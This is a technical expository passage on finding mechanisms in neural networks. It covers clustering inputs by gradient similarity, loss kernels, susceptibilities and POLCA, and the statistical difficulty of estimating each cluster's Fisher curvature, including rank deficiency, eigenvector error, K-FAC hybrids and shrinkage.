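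4. Sort the tokens into 400 clusters by spectral clustering. This takes the leading eigenvectors of a rescaled similarity matrix and uses each token's entries in them as its coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups nearby tokens around 400 centres.

They applied it to the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. This model has only 19 million parameters, not counting the weights that convert tokens to and from vectors, but 10,000 gradients of that size still contain about 190 billion numbers.

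They made several choices so that the clusters would reflect the model's internal computation. They used confident, correct predictions because a model that gets a token wrong may have no mechanism for predicting it. They left out the gradients of the embedding and unembedding weights, which convert tokens to and from vectors, because these gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.

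Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. One more abstract cluster contained tokens that continued numerical sequences, so the correct predictions were many different numbers. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later".

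Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text. These tokens are very common, and in early experiments the method had trouble putting them in the same cluster. This exception is worrying because induction heads, which do this copying, are one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. A method that groups inputs by mechanism should put these tokens together, even though grouping by output would scatter them because the copied token can be anything.

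The method also assumes that each token is monogenic, meaning that its prediction depends on only one mechanism. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic, and their measurements support that. They followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens it dropped suddenly at one size, as expected if the larger model had learned the one skill needed to predict the token. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which suggests that they are polygenic, meaning that their predictions depend on several mechanisms. A partition puts a polygenic token in only one cluster, although it belongs in several.

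### A test with known subtasks

Michaud and colleagues checked the method on multitask sparse parity, a simpler version of the odd-or-even problem with switches, where they knew the right clusters. Each of its 500 subtasks has its own switch that selects three of the other 100 bits, and exactly one switch is on at a time. The subtask of rank $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so the second most common is about 38% as common as the first.

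They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and clustered its gradients on 10,000 inputs that it had learned almost perfectly. On average, gradients from the same subtask were more alike than gradients from different subtasks, but the clusters did not have the right sizes. On a logarithmic plot of cluster size against rank, the slope was about −1.1 when it should have been −1.4. A slope of −1.4 would make the 100th-largest cluster about 630 times smaller than the largest, while a slope of −1.1 makes it only about 160 times smaller.

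So the clusters were too even in size, possibly because k-means tends to split large groups and merge small ones. The sign problem may also have contributed, because the answer is odd for half the inputs in each subtask and even for the other half. Probably no method could have found the rarest subtasks, since the least common one should appear less than once in 10,000 inputs.

This affects how much we can conclude from the language model, where the slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues expected −1.08, based on how fast the loss falls with model size. They considered the two values compatible because they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. However, the parity test was off by 0.3 in the opposite direction, so the agreement is weak evidence for the clusters. The slope is also an indirect measure, because clusters can have the right sizes but the wrong members.

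Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation that suggests why the task is hard. They generated artificial gradients by adding random noise to one fixed vector per subtask. The results looked most like the language model's when the gradients had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was twice as large as the signal. At that noise level, two gradients from the same subtask have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, which is 0.56 on the angular scale, compared with 0.50 for unrelated gradients.

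### Small gradients on well-learned inputs

Choosing confident predictions creates a problem of its own. With $f_m$ for the logit of answer $m$ and $p_m$ for its probability, the gradient on an input with right answer $y$ is

$$g=\sum_{m\neq y}p_m\left(\nabla f_m-\nabla f_y\right).$$

Every term contains the probability of a wrong answer, so confident predictions have gradients close to zero.

Cosine similarity divides each gradient by its length, so clustering by it can still work when some gradients are very short. But length matters again when we compute each cluster's curvature. With two possible answers, an input predicted at 90% has a gradient about 100 times as long as a similar input predicted at 99.9%, so it counts 10,000 times as much in the empirical Fisher. A cluster's matrix could then depend almost entirely on its few least certain inputs. In the true Fisher the ratio is smaller,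 but still about 90. We can remove the difference by using normalised gradients for the curvature too.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs in a way that does not need large gradients. They sample many slightly altered versions of the network, using the same noisy gradient steps as the local learning coefficient, and record the loss on every input each time. The loss kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses across these samples:

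$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}_w\left[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\right].$$

If the same changes to the weights damage both predictions, the covariance is high.

A short expansion shows how this relates to gradients and curvature. Suppose that the changes to the weights are small and Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. To second order,

$$K(z,z')\approx\sigma^2\,g_z\cdot g_{z'}+\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\operatorname{tr}\left(H_zH_{z'}\right),$$

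where $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on input $z$ alone. The first term is the gradient similarity. The second compares the curvature of the two inputs, and it remains when both gradients are zero. Real samples spread further in flat directions than in sharp ones, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that the loss kernel can link well-learned inputs whose gradients contain almost no signal.

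Adam and colleagues proved that the covariance is zero if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights. They then trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97). Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. The inputs formed two groups, plus a small third group for divisions of zero. This was an easy test because the two tasks used different tokens for their numbers, so they shared no inputs or outputs. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the network computes the two operations separately.

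Their larger experiment used an image classifier called Inception-v1 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The most similar images often belonged to related categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. However, the result depended on how strongly the sampling pulled the weights back towards their trained values. Similar images tended to share a colour when the pull was weak and a category when it was strong. A network plausibly has mechanisms for both, so both groupings could be real. But they would partition the data differently, and we can't determine from the kernel which one to use.

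In another version of the experiment, they gave 1,000 of the training images wrong labels, and these images formed their own group. Bernstein and colleagues had found no such link between mislabelled images, but they used a different, smaller network, so the results may not conflict. Inputs may also group together because small changes to the weights easily disrupt them all, even if they don't share a mechanism.

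### Similarity driven by the output token

The formula for the gradient shows that two inputs can also have similar gradients because they have the same right answer, even if the model reaches it by different mechanisms. For the final biases, the gradient of each logit is the same on every input, and the gradients of different logits are perpendicular and equally long. If two inputs have the same right answer, but each has a different runner-up that takes all the remaining probability, the cosine similarity of their gradients is 0.5. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers, the similarity is close to 1. If the two inputs have no likely answers in common, it is about 0. Clustering these gradients would therefore sort the inputs largely by the predicted token, whatever computation produced it.

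Leaving out the last layer reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. In an earlier layer, where the gradient is the outer product $ba^\top$ from K-FAC, the dot product for two inputs is

$$(a\cdot a')\,(b\cdot b').$$

The first factor compares the layer's inputs, and the second compares how the layer's output affects the loss. Backpropagation starts from the errors in the model's output, so in the last few layers the second factor probably still depends heavily on the predicted token. In a transformer, the full expression is a sum of such products, because the same weights act at every position in the text.

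Adam and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem. After only ten sampling steps on an untrained model, which has no learned mechanisms, the correlations between losses were enough to recover every input's label. They attribute this to noise in the last layer's weights, which raises or lowers the loss on all inputs with the same label together.

For their maps of ImageNet, they therefore ignored similarities between images with the same label. The untrained network then showed almost no structure, and the groups of related categories emerged during training. Gradient clustering could also be run on an untrained network as a check. This would take little compute, and any clusters found in that network can't be learned mechanisms.

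The best evidence that clusters can reflect more than the output token comes from Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They studied a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and also sampled altered versions of its weights. For each attention head $C$ and each token $y$ in context $x$, they computed a susceptibility,

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}_w\left[\phi_C(w),\,\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right],$$

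where $\phi_C$ is a quantity that depends on head $C$ and $L$ is the average loss. This describes each token by one number per head, instead of by a gradient with millions of entries. Gordon and colleagues note that there would be a formal relationship between their clusters and those of Michaud and colleagues if the loss had no flat directions.

They computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups with many links inside and few to the rest (low conductance), removing each group before looking for the next. This produced 510 clusters. The asterisk had some clusters for multiplication and another for emphasis, and opening and closing quotation marks were in separate clusters. Other clusters contained several tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Sorting by output token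 alone could not separate different uses of the same token or group different tokens by role.

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. The features came from a different Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Several features are normally active on the same token, while their method puts each token in a single cluster. The two methods could also agree because both respond to a token and the few words before it, in which case their agreement would not show that either one identifies mechanisms.

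When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster were still much closer together than random sets of tokens. But all these models learned from the same text, and Gordon and colleagues say that a cluster forms when many tokens follow a strong pattern in the data and the model has learned to respond to it. That the clusters persist is therefore good evidence that the patterns are real, but it doesn't show that each pattern has its own mechanism.

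### Dependence on the scale of the weights

We can often change a network's weights without changing what it computes, but this can drastically change gradient similarity. Adam and colleagues give the example of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, the network's output stays the same for every input.

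Consider one such neuron with incoming weights $u=(1,1)$, outgoing weight 1 and output $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)$. On the input $(1,0)$, the gradient of $f$ with respect to the three weights is $(1,0,1)$, and on the input $(0,1)$ it is $(0,1,1)$. The cosine similarity is 0.5. After the rescaling, the gradients are $(1/c,\,0,\,c)$ and $(0,\,1/c,\,c)$, and the similarity is

$$\frac{c^4}{1+c^4}.$$

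This is 0.94 for $c=2$ and 0.06 for $c=\tfrac12$. We can therefore make the two inputs look almost identical or almost unrelated without changing the function. The eigenvectors of the Fisher also depend on the scaling, so computing curvature afterwards does not correct the mistake.

One remedy is to measure gradient similarity relative to the Fisher, using $g^\top F^{-1}g'$ instead of $g\cdot g'$. If new coordinates $\eta$ satisfy $\theta=T\eta$ for an invertible matrix $T$, the gradient becomes $T^\top g$ and the Fisher becomes $T^\top FT$. The factors of $T$ cancel, so the similarity stays the same.

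This works well in the two-weight example. Gradients of different mechanisms have a similarity of exactly 0, even though the mechanisms are 60 degrees apart. Two gradients of the same mechanism have a similarity of 1.1 for the common mechanism and 10 for the rare one, so the rare inputs stand out.

It fails completely, however, when there are fewer inputs than weights. The empirical Fisher then has no inverse. We could invert it only in the directions where it is nonzero, but if the gradients are linearly independent, this gives

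$$M\tilde F^{+}M^\top=N\,I,$$

where $\tilde F^{+}$ is that partial inverse. Every input then has a similarity of exactly zero with every other. With 10,000 tokens and 19 million weights, we should expect this outcome.

The standard workaround is to add a constant multiple of the identity matrix to the Fisher before inverting. But the identity treats all weights alike whatever their units, so the result again depends somewhat on how the weights are scaled. The loss kernel involves a similar compromise. Near a minimum, its samples spread roughly according to the inverse of the curvature plus such a constant, where the constant is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. The setting that switched the neighbours from colour to category therefore also controls how much the scaling of the weights matters. Adam and colleagues suggest that a version of the kernel defined for unlimited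 data might be independent of the scaling, but leave this to future work.

### Changes in the loss during training

We can also compare inputs by how the network learned them, if someone saved copies of it during training. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, found that the choice of what to compare matters a great deal. They used logic puzzles that each give a chain of statements, such as "r is 1", "y is not r" and "b is not y", and ask for the value of one variable. They treated each of the five positions in the chain as a separate skill and tried to recover these skills by running k-means on 500 puzzles.

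| Feature used for clustering | Puzzles in the right group |
|---|---|
| Text representations from networks not trained on the puzzles | 24–25% |
| Text representations from the trained network | 38% |
| Losses recorded during ten training runs | 61% |

The first result is barely better than guessing among five skills. The last used 1,200 numbers for each puzzle, from 120 points in each of ten runs with different mixtures of puzzles. Chen and colleagues did not test gradients, so we can't tell how well they would do. But the same algorithm split the same puzzles very differently depending on the feature, and even the best feature put two in five puzzles in the wrong group.

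*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* combines losses and gradients in a method called POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. This is the method that recovered carrying in three-digit addition. It starts by choosing directions in weight space. Every 200 training steps, it computes the Hessian of the average loss and adds the sharpest direction perpendicular to those already chosen, up to 50 in total. For each direction $b$, it then estimates how much the network's movement along $b$ changed the loss on each token:

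$$\left(b\cdot\nabla\ell_x(\theta_t)\right)\left(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\right),$$

plus a small second-order correction. Adding up these changes gives one curve per token for each direction. The method clusters the curves separately for each direction, so a token can belong to different clusters along different directions. This suits polygenic inputs better than a single partition does.

The study compared several kinds of curve by the proportion of carries in the best cluster that each one produced:

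| What the curves record | Carries in the best cluster |
|---|---|
| Total loss | 51.4% |
| Squared gradient along the Hessian directions | 66.4% |
| Loss changes due to the 50 largest individual weights | 79.2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% |
| POLCA with the Hessian directions | 97.3% |

If the digits are random, about 45% of tens digits and 50% of hundreds digits involve a carry, so the result for the total loss is about the same as with no separation.

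The second row is the most directly relevant to curvature, because the squared gradient along a direction is the token's contribution to the empirical Fisher in that direction. Tracking it over training recovered carrying much less well than POLCA did, although both used the same Hessian directions. One reason may be that squaring removes the sign, so the curve no longer shows whether a movement helped or hurt. Unlike the squared gradient, POLCA also accounts for how far the network moved.

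The result for random directions suggests that the Hessian was not essential either. But the best cluster from random directions missed more of the carries, and random directions were much worse at revealing skills that the network learned late in training. All five figures also somewhat overstate how well the clustering works, because each comes from the best of many clusters.

### The number of clusters

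None of these methods can determine the right number of clusters from the gradients alone. Michaud and colleagues therefore ran their method with many different numbers of clusters and estimated the slope from all the results together. Their examples come from the run with 400 clusters. With 200 or 800, some of the skills they found might have merged or split.

The number of large eigenvalues of the similarity matrix can differ from the number of groups. These are also the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher, so counting them gives the number of dimensions instead. For example, three mechanisms with gradients at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane produce three groups but only two nonzero eigenvalues.

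Some algorithms don't need to be given the number of clusters, but they have other settings that influence it. The one used with POLCA needs a minimum cluster size, which was 150 tokens in the addition experiment. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* reports that the experimenters chose its clustering settings for their performance on addition, where the right answer was known. The method of Gordon and colleagues has settings for the number of neighbours per token and the maximum conductance of a cluster, and they found the results robust to reasonable changes in both.

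The number of clusters also doesn't reliably indicate the number of mechanisms. With the same method, Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters in the smallest Pythia model but only 241 to 358 in larger ones. The larger models seem unlikely to have fewer mechanisms. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may work less well with more weights, distances may be noisier in higher dimensions, and models that respond to more patterns may have less distinct clusters.

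Using more clusters also leaves fewer inputs in each. With 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters, the average cluster has 25 tokens from which to estimate a curvature matrix for 19 million weights.

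## Rank deficiency and noise when clusters are small

The empirical Fisher of a 25-token cluster averages the outer products of only 25 gradients, so its rank is at most 25 and any direction perpendicular to all the gradients has zero curvature. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights, the curvature is zero in more than 99.999% of the dimensions.

The full Fisher can have a higher rank because it uses the gradient for every possible answer. With $C$ classes, one input's Fisher has rank at most $C-1$ because its probability-weighted gradients sum to zero. The Fisher for $n$ inputs therefore has rank at most $n(C-1)$.

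Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, estimated the Fisher information matrix of a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights from 1,500 samples. With ten classes, its rank is at most 13,500, or 5% of the number of weights. To judge whether they had enough samples, they added more and found that the eigenvalues converged quickly. But eigenvectors can keep changing after the eigenvalues have converged.

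For a language model, the bound $n(C-1)$ is too loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows a rank of up to 1.25 million for 25 inputs. But if we leave out the unembedding weights, the remaining weights affect each token's logits only through one vector, which has 512 entries in the smallest Pythia model. Each token then adds at most 512 to the rank, so 25 tokens add at most 12,800. Even the full Fisher is therefore zero in over 99.9% of the dimensions.

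### Zero curvature from lack of data

A direction can have zero curvature because the network doesn't use it for this kind of input, or because we had too few inputs to notice that it does. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a LessWrong essay, gives a way to separate the two. In a network with one output, each input can constrain at most one direction in weight space, so with $n$ inputs and $D$ weights, at least $D-n$ directions must look flat whatever the network computes. Any additional flat directions come from linear dependence between the gradients, which the essay attributes mostly to discarded information. If two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, their gradients are identical in all later layers.

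If 25 inputs give a matrix of rank 25, we can't infer anything about the network from the zero eigenvalues. If the rank is only 3, the inputs' gradients probably share a small set of directions. Real gradients vary too much to be exactly linearly dependent, so a more practical check is to take another input of the same kind and measure how much of its gradient lies in the span of the first 25 gradients.

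Suppose every gradient has length 1, with a share $s=0.2$ of its squared length along a single mechanism. The rest is random noise, different for each input and spread over a great many dimensions. The noise is then twice as long as the signal, as in the simulation that best resembled the gradients of a language model. The share of a new gradient's squared length that lies in the span of the first $n$ is

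$$\frac{ns^2}{1-s+ns},$$

which is 17% for $n=25$. The other 83% lies in directions where the cluster's matrix has zero curvature. It would be a mistake to call those directions flat for this kind of input.

Yet the same matrix locates the mechanism fairly well. Its leading eigenvector is the average gradient, scaled to length 1. Averaging leaves the signal intact but reduces the noise, so the angle $\varphi$ between the eigenvector and the mechanism satisfies

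$$\tan\varphi=\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{ns}}.$$

With 25 inputs the angle is 22 degrees, whereas a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions would almost certainly be close to 90 degrees away. Low rank does little harm here because the mechanism has only one dimension and every input samples it.

A mechanism with several dimensions is harder to sample. If only one in 20 of the cluster's inputs uses one of those dimensions, the 25 sampled inputs have a 28% chance of including none that do. The matrix then looks clean and low-dimensional but omits part of the mechanism.

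### Spread in the eigenvalues

Noise also distorts the eigenvalues that aren't zero. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967, describes this for vectors of pure noise. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of $D$ dimensions, so that every eigenvalue should be 1. If we estimate the matrix from $n$ vectors and both numbers are large, the nonzero eigenvalues fall between

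$$\left(1-\sqrt{D/n}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{D/n}\right)^2.$$

If the true eigenvalues all equal 1, the eigenvalues estimated from 4,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions range from 0.25 to 2.25, so some directions look nine times as sharp as others when they are equally sharp. The error is worse when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. For 25 vectors in 19 million dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives 25 nonzero eigenvalues, all about 760,000 times their true value, because the estimate concentrates roughly the correct total variance in 25 directions.

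In the cluster with one noisy mechanism, the leading eigenvalue should be 0.2, but its estimate from $n$ inputs is $0.2+0.8/n$. The estimate is 0.23 for 25 inputs, 0.36 for five and 1 for a single input, so a cluster's curvature appears more concentrated along one direction when the cluster is smaller. With 25 inputs, the other 24 nonzero eigenvalues are about 0.03, and their eigenvectors are almost entirely noise.

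### Error in the eigenvectors

The standard bound on the error of an eigenvector is a theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that uses only the gaps between the true eigenvalues. If $\hat F$ is the estimate of a matrix $F$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, the angle between the estimated eigenvector $\hat v_j$ and the true one satisfies

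$$\sin\angle(\hat v_j,v_j)\le\frac{2\,\lVert\hat F-F\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\;\lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The numerator is twice the size of the noise, measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue of $\hat F-F$. The denominator is the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue, which for the leading eigenvector is the second-largest eigenvalue. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the gap as the strength of the signal, so the bound compares noise with signal.

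In the 25-input cluster, the gap is 0.2 and the noise is 0.098, so the bound on the sine is 0.98. This guarantees only that the error is below about 77 degrees. The actual error is 22 degrees, so the bound is very loose here, but Yu and colleagues show that it can't be improved in general. If the true eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and noise changes them to just under 2 and exactly 2 without rotating the eigenvectors, the second direction becomes the leading eigenvector. Noise barely larger than half the gap has then caused an error of 90 degrees.

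*Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) proves a bound that works with smaller gaps when the noise is not strongly correlated with the true matrix. The bound might not help much with Fishers, because their sampling noise comes from the same gradients as the signal. In the example, the largest part of that noise links the mechanism's own direction to a random one.

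Small gaps matter most when a cluster contains two mechanisms of similar strength. If their eigenvalues are 0.11 and 0.10 and the noise is 0.01, the bound does not limit the error in either eigenvector. The plane that contains both eigenvectors is much more reliable, because the relevant gap is then between 0.10 and zero. The general version of the theorem adds a factor of $\sqrt2$ for a plane and limits the plane's error to about 16 degrees. We should therefore trust the leading subspace of a small cluster more than the individual eigenvectors inside it.

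### Effective rank and sample size

The number of inputs we need depends less on the number of weights than on how the curvature is distributed. A useful measure is the effective rank, which *On the sample covariance matrix estimator of reduced effective rank population matrices* (2012) credits to Roman Vershynin:

$$r(F)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(F)}{\lambda_{\max}(F)}.$$

The effective rank is the total curvature divided by the leading eigenvalue. It is 1 if all the curvature lies along one direction and $D$ if the curvature is the same in every direction. In the noisy cluster, the total curvature is 1 and the leading eigenvalue is 0.2, so the effective rank is 5, even though there are 19 million weights.

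*Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) describes Koltchinskii and Lounici's theorem that, for Gaussian data, the error of the estimated matrix relative to its leading eigenvalue depends only on $r/n$, up to constant factors, where $r$ is the effective rank and $n$ is the number of inputs. When $r$ is smaller than $n$, this relative error grows like $\sqrt{r/n}$. For an effective rank of 5 and 25 inputs, $\sqrt{r/n}$ is 0.45, close to the actual relative error of 0.49. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 500 inputs.

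Splitting the data also need not make the estimates worse. Suppose there are 400 equally common mechanisms, all perpendicular and all with the same noise as before. Each one accounts for 0.2/400 of the pooled curvature, so the effective rank of the pooled matrix is 2,000. With 10,000 inputs, $r/n$ is 0.2. After a perfect split, each cluster has an effective rank of 5 and 25 inputs, so $r/n$ is still 0.2. The smaller sample doesn't hurt the estimate because the inputs we left out contained no information about the cluster's mechanism. If we split one of these clusters in half, the effective rank stays at 5 but the number of inputs drops, so the estimate gets worse with no benefit in return.

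Real gradients may well be noisier than Gaussian ones. Some noise directions are also shared between inputs, such as those that raise the probability of a common token, and averaging doesn't remove noise that points the same way in every gradient.

### What the empirical Fisher adds to the problem

Everything so far assumes gradients of equal length. But in a small cluster, the extra weight that the empirical Fisher gives to uncertain predictions can let one input dominate. Suppose a cluster has 25 inputs with two possible answers each, and the network predicts 24 of them with 99% confidence and one with 90%. The uncertain input then counts about 100 times as much as each of the others. Multiplying the participation ratio of the squared gradient lengths by 25 gives an effective number of only about 1.5 inputs, compared with about 10 for the true Fisher.

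Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one only if the model can represent the true distribution of answers and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. The usual defence of the empirical Fisher requires only that the network fit the data well. Large networks usually fail the second condition because they can fit nearly all of their training examples, and high accuracy doesn't show that the first holds. In a simple classification problem, Kunstner and colleagues found that the two matrices agreed for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy but differed for misspecified models with at least 85%.

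They also point out that the empirical Fisher mixes two quantities. For a cluster with average gradient $m_k$, the decomposition is

$$\tilde F_k=\operatorname{Cov}_k(g)+m_km_k^\top.$$

Training brings the average gradient over all the data close to zero, but the average over one cluster, $m_k$, can be far from zero. A small step against $m_k$ would improve the predictions in this cluster, but at a minimum of the overall loss, gradients from other clusters must offset $m_k$. The second term can therefore dominate the matrix and reflect a compromise between clusters instead of how sensitive the predictions are. The true Fisher has no such term, because the gradients for each input average to zero over labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

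Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in nearly all cases, and note that we can estimate it without bias by drawing one answer per input from the network's predictions, which takes the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. This works well over millions of tokens but can fail badly in a small cluster. If the network gives one of two answers a probability of 99.9%, then 99.9% of that input's Fisher comes from the unlikely answer, which we would draw only once in 1,000 draws. In a cluster of 25 such inputs, we have a 97.5% chance of never drawing it, which would make our estimate 1,000 times too small. For small clusters of confident predictions, it is better to sum over the possible answers exactly, or at least to draw the unlikely ones more often and correct for the extra draws.

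### K-FAC within a cluster

K-FAC seems to solve the rank problem, because its factors are much smaller than the full matrix. With one activation vector and one output gradient for each of $n$ tokens, the factors $A_k$ and $B_k$ each have rank at most $n$. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of its factors' ranks, so $A_k\otimes B_k$ can have rank up to $n^2$, while the exact matrix computed from the same $n$ gradients has rank at most $n$.

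Suppose a cluster has 25 tokens. If their activations are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are their output gradients, the exact matrix has 25 nonzero eigenvalues of 1/25, while K-FAC's has 625 of 1/625. The total curvature is the same, but 96% of K-FAC's lies in directions that pair one token's activation with another token's gradient. Because the 625 eigenvalues are equal, we can't use them to tell these directions from the 25 that came from actual tokens.

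Computing K-FAC separately for each cluster removes hybrids between clusters but not within them. The remaining hybrids do little harm if a cluster's tokens share a mechanism, because the tokens then have similar activations and output gradients, and the hybrids resemble the real directions.

A larger dataset helps less than one might expect. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for their factors. Suppose we sort that many tokens into 400 clusters with sizes proportional to 1/rank, so that the second-largest is half the size of the largest. The largest cluster would have about 3 million tokens and the smallest about 7,600.

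The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 has vectors of 4,096 numbers between its layers and 11,008 neurons in each MLP (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). For a matrix that feeds into these neurons, the activation factor is 4,096 wide and the output-gradient factor is 11,008 wide. The 124 smallest clusters, nearly a third of the total, each have too few tokens to give the wider factor full rank. In the smallest cluster, at least 3,400 of that factor's eigenvalues are zero for this reason.

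The narrower factor can have full rank but is still noisy. If all its true eigenvalues were 1, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that estimates from 7,600 tokens would range from 0.07 to 3.0. Neighbouring tokens in a document also tend to have similar activations, so the effective number of tokens is probably smaller than 7,600.

The product of the two factors has positive curvature in about 31 million of the weight matrix's 45 million dimensions. The exact curvature matrix, with one gradient per token, would have positive curvature in at most 7,600. A K-FAC spectrum that looks nearly complete therefore doesn't show that a cluster has enough data.

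### Mixing against noise

A larger cluster is less noisy but more likely to include inputs that use another mechanism. We can compare the two costs by adding contamination to the noisy example. Suppose that 20% of the inputs use a different mechanism 60 degrees away, with the same amount of noise. The angle between the cluster's leading eigenvector and the mechanism we want is:

| Inputs in the cluster | No contamination | 20% contamination |
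|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22° | 24° |
| 100 | 11° | 14° |
| 1,000 | 4° | 8° |

Noise causes almost all of the error with 25 inputs, so purifying the cluster further would help little, but with 1,000 inputs most of the error comes from contamination. A contaminated cluster of 100 gives a more accurate estimate than a pure cluster of 25, so splitting too finely can be worse than mixing mechanisms.

Statisticians often deal with noisy matrices by shrinkage, which means averaging the estimate with a more stable target. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed how to choose the amount of shrinkage from the data, using a multiple of the identity matrix as the target. This makes the zero eigenvalues positive but can't improve the directions, because adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix leaves its eigenvectors unchanged.

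For clusters, the pooled matrix is a more useful target:

$$\hat F_k(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\hat F_k+\alpha F.$$

At $\alpha=0$ we have the cluster's own estimate, and at $\alpha=1$ we are back to the average over all the data. Let $V$ be the average squared distance between a single input's matrix and the cluster's true matrix $F_k$, adding up the squared differences of all the entries. If we treat the pooled matrix as free of noise, the expected squared error is

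$$(1-\alpha)^2\frac Vn+\alpha^2\lVert F-F_k\rVert^2,$$

and the best weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{V/n}{V/n+\lVert F-F_k\rVert^2}.$$

Small clusters and clusters that resemble the rest of the data get more shrinkage. Suppose the noisy mechanism is the rare one from the two-weight example, so that 90% of inputs use the common mechanism 60 degrees away. For a pure cluster of 25 inputs, $V/n$ is 0.038 and $\lVert F-F_k\rVert^2$ is 0.049, so the best weight is 0.44. For a pure cluster of 250 inputs, the best weight is 0.07.

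With 25 inputs, this shrinkage reduces the expected squared error of the matrix by 44%, but increases the angle between the leading eigenvector and the rare mechanism from 22 to 24 degrees. Shrinkage reduces the random error in the eigenvector, but also pulls it towards the common mechanism, which slightly outweighs the improvement. The formula minimises the error of the whole matrix, while we care about only one direction in it.

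This happens because shrinking towards the pooled matrix contaminates the cluster's matrix with curvature from the other clusters. By the averaging identity, their curvature gets a total weight of $\alpha(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the cluster's share of the data. In the example, this weight is 40%. The rarest mechanisms are affected most, because their clusters are the smallest and so get the most shrinkage, and because the pooled matrix contains almost none of their curvature.

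A closer target would reduce this bias. If addition and subtraction are branches of a larger arithmetic cluster, we could shrink each towards arithmetic instead of towards all the data. The formula is the same, but $\lVert F-F_k\rVert$ becomes the distance to the parent cluster, which we expect to be smaller. This still relies on grouping the right clusters together.

K-FAC needs extra care, because shrinking its two factors separately gives

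$$\big((1-\alpha)A_k+\alpha A\big)\otimes\big((1-\alpha)B_k+\alpha B\big),$$

which contains the terms $A_k\otimes B$ and $A\otimes B_k$. These pair the cluster's activations with every other cluster's output gradients and the reverse, so they bring back the hybrids that the split removed. We can avoid this by shrinking the product instead of the factors, but the result is no longer a single Kronecker product and is harder to invert or decompose. Some such stabilisation is hard to avoid if we want to learn the clusters and their matrices together, since a mixture component with zero variance in most directions can collapse onto a handful of inputs.

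## Learning the clusters and their curvature together

We can also start with a guessed partition, which is probably wrong, and improve it. We compute each cluster's curvature, move every input to the cluster whose curvature best fits its gradient, and repeat until no input moves. In the two-weight example, one round corrected the partition after 20 inputs of each kind had swapped clusters. Statisticians have long used this method when estimating the groups and assigning their members depend on each other. We don't need to know the mechanisms, but we do need a good enough first guess and a model of how gradients are distributed within a cluster.

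### A mixture of zero-mean Gaussians

A mixture-of-curvature model treats the gradients as random draws from $K$ sources. To produce a gradient, we pick cluster $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $F_k$:

$$p(g)=\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k\,\mathcal N(g;0,F_k),\qquad \mathcal N(g;0,F_k)=\frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12g^\top F_k^{-1}g\right)}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|F_k|^{1/2}}.$$

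The covariance of a zero-mean Gaussian is the average outer product of its draws, so $F_k$ is the curvature of cluster $k$. A zero mean suits the true Fisher because the gradients used to compute it average to zero on each input. The density is also the same for $g$ and $-g$, which avoids the sign problem of cosine similarity.

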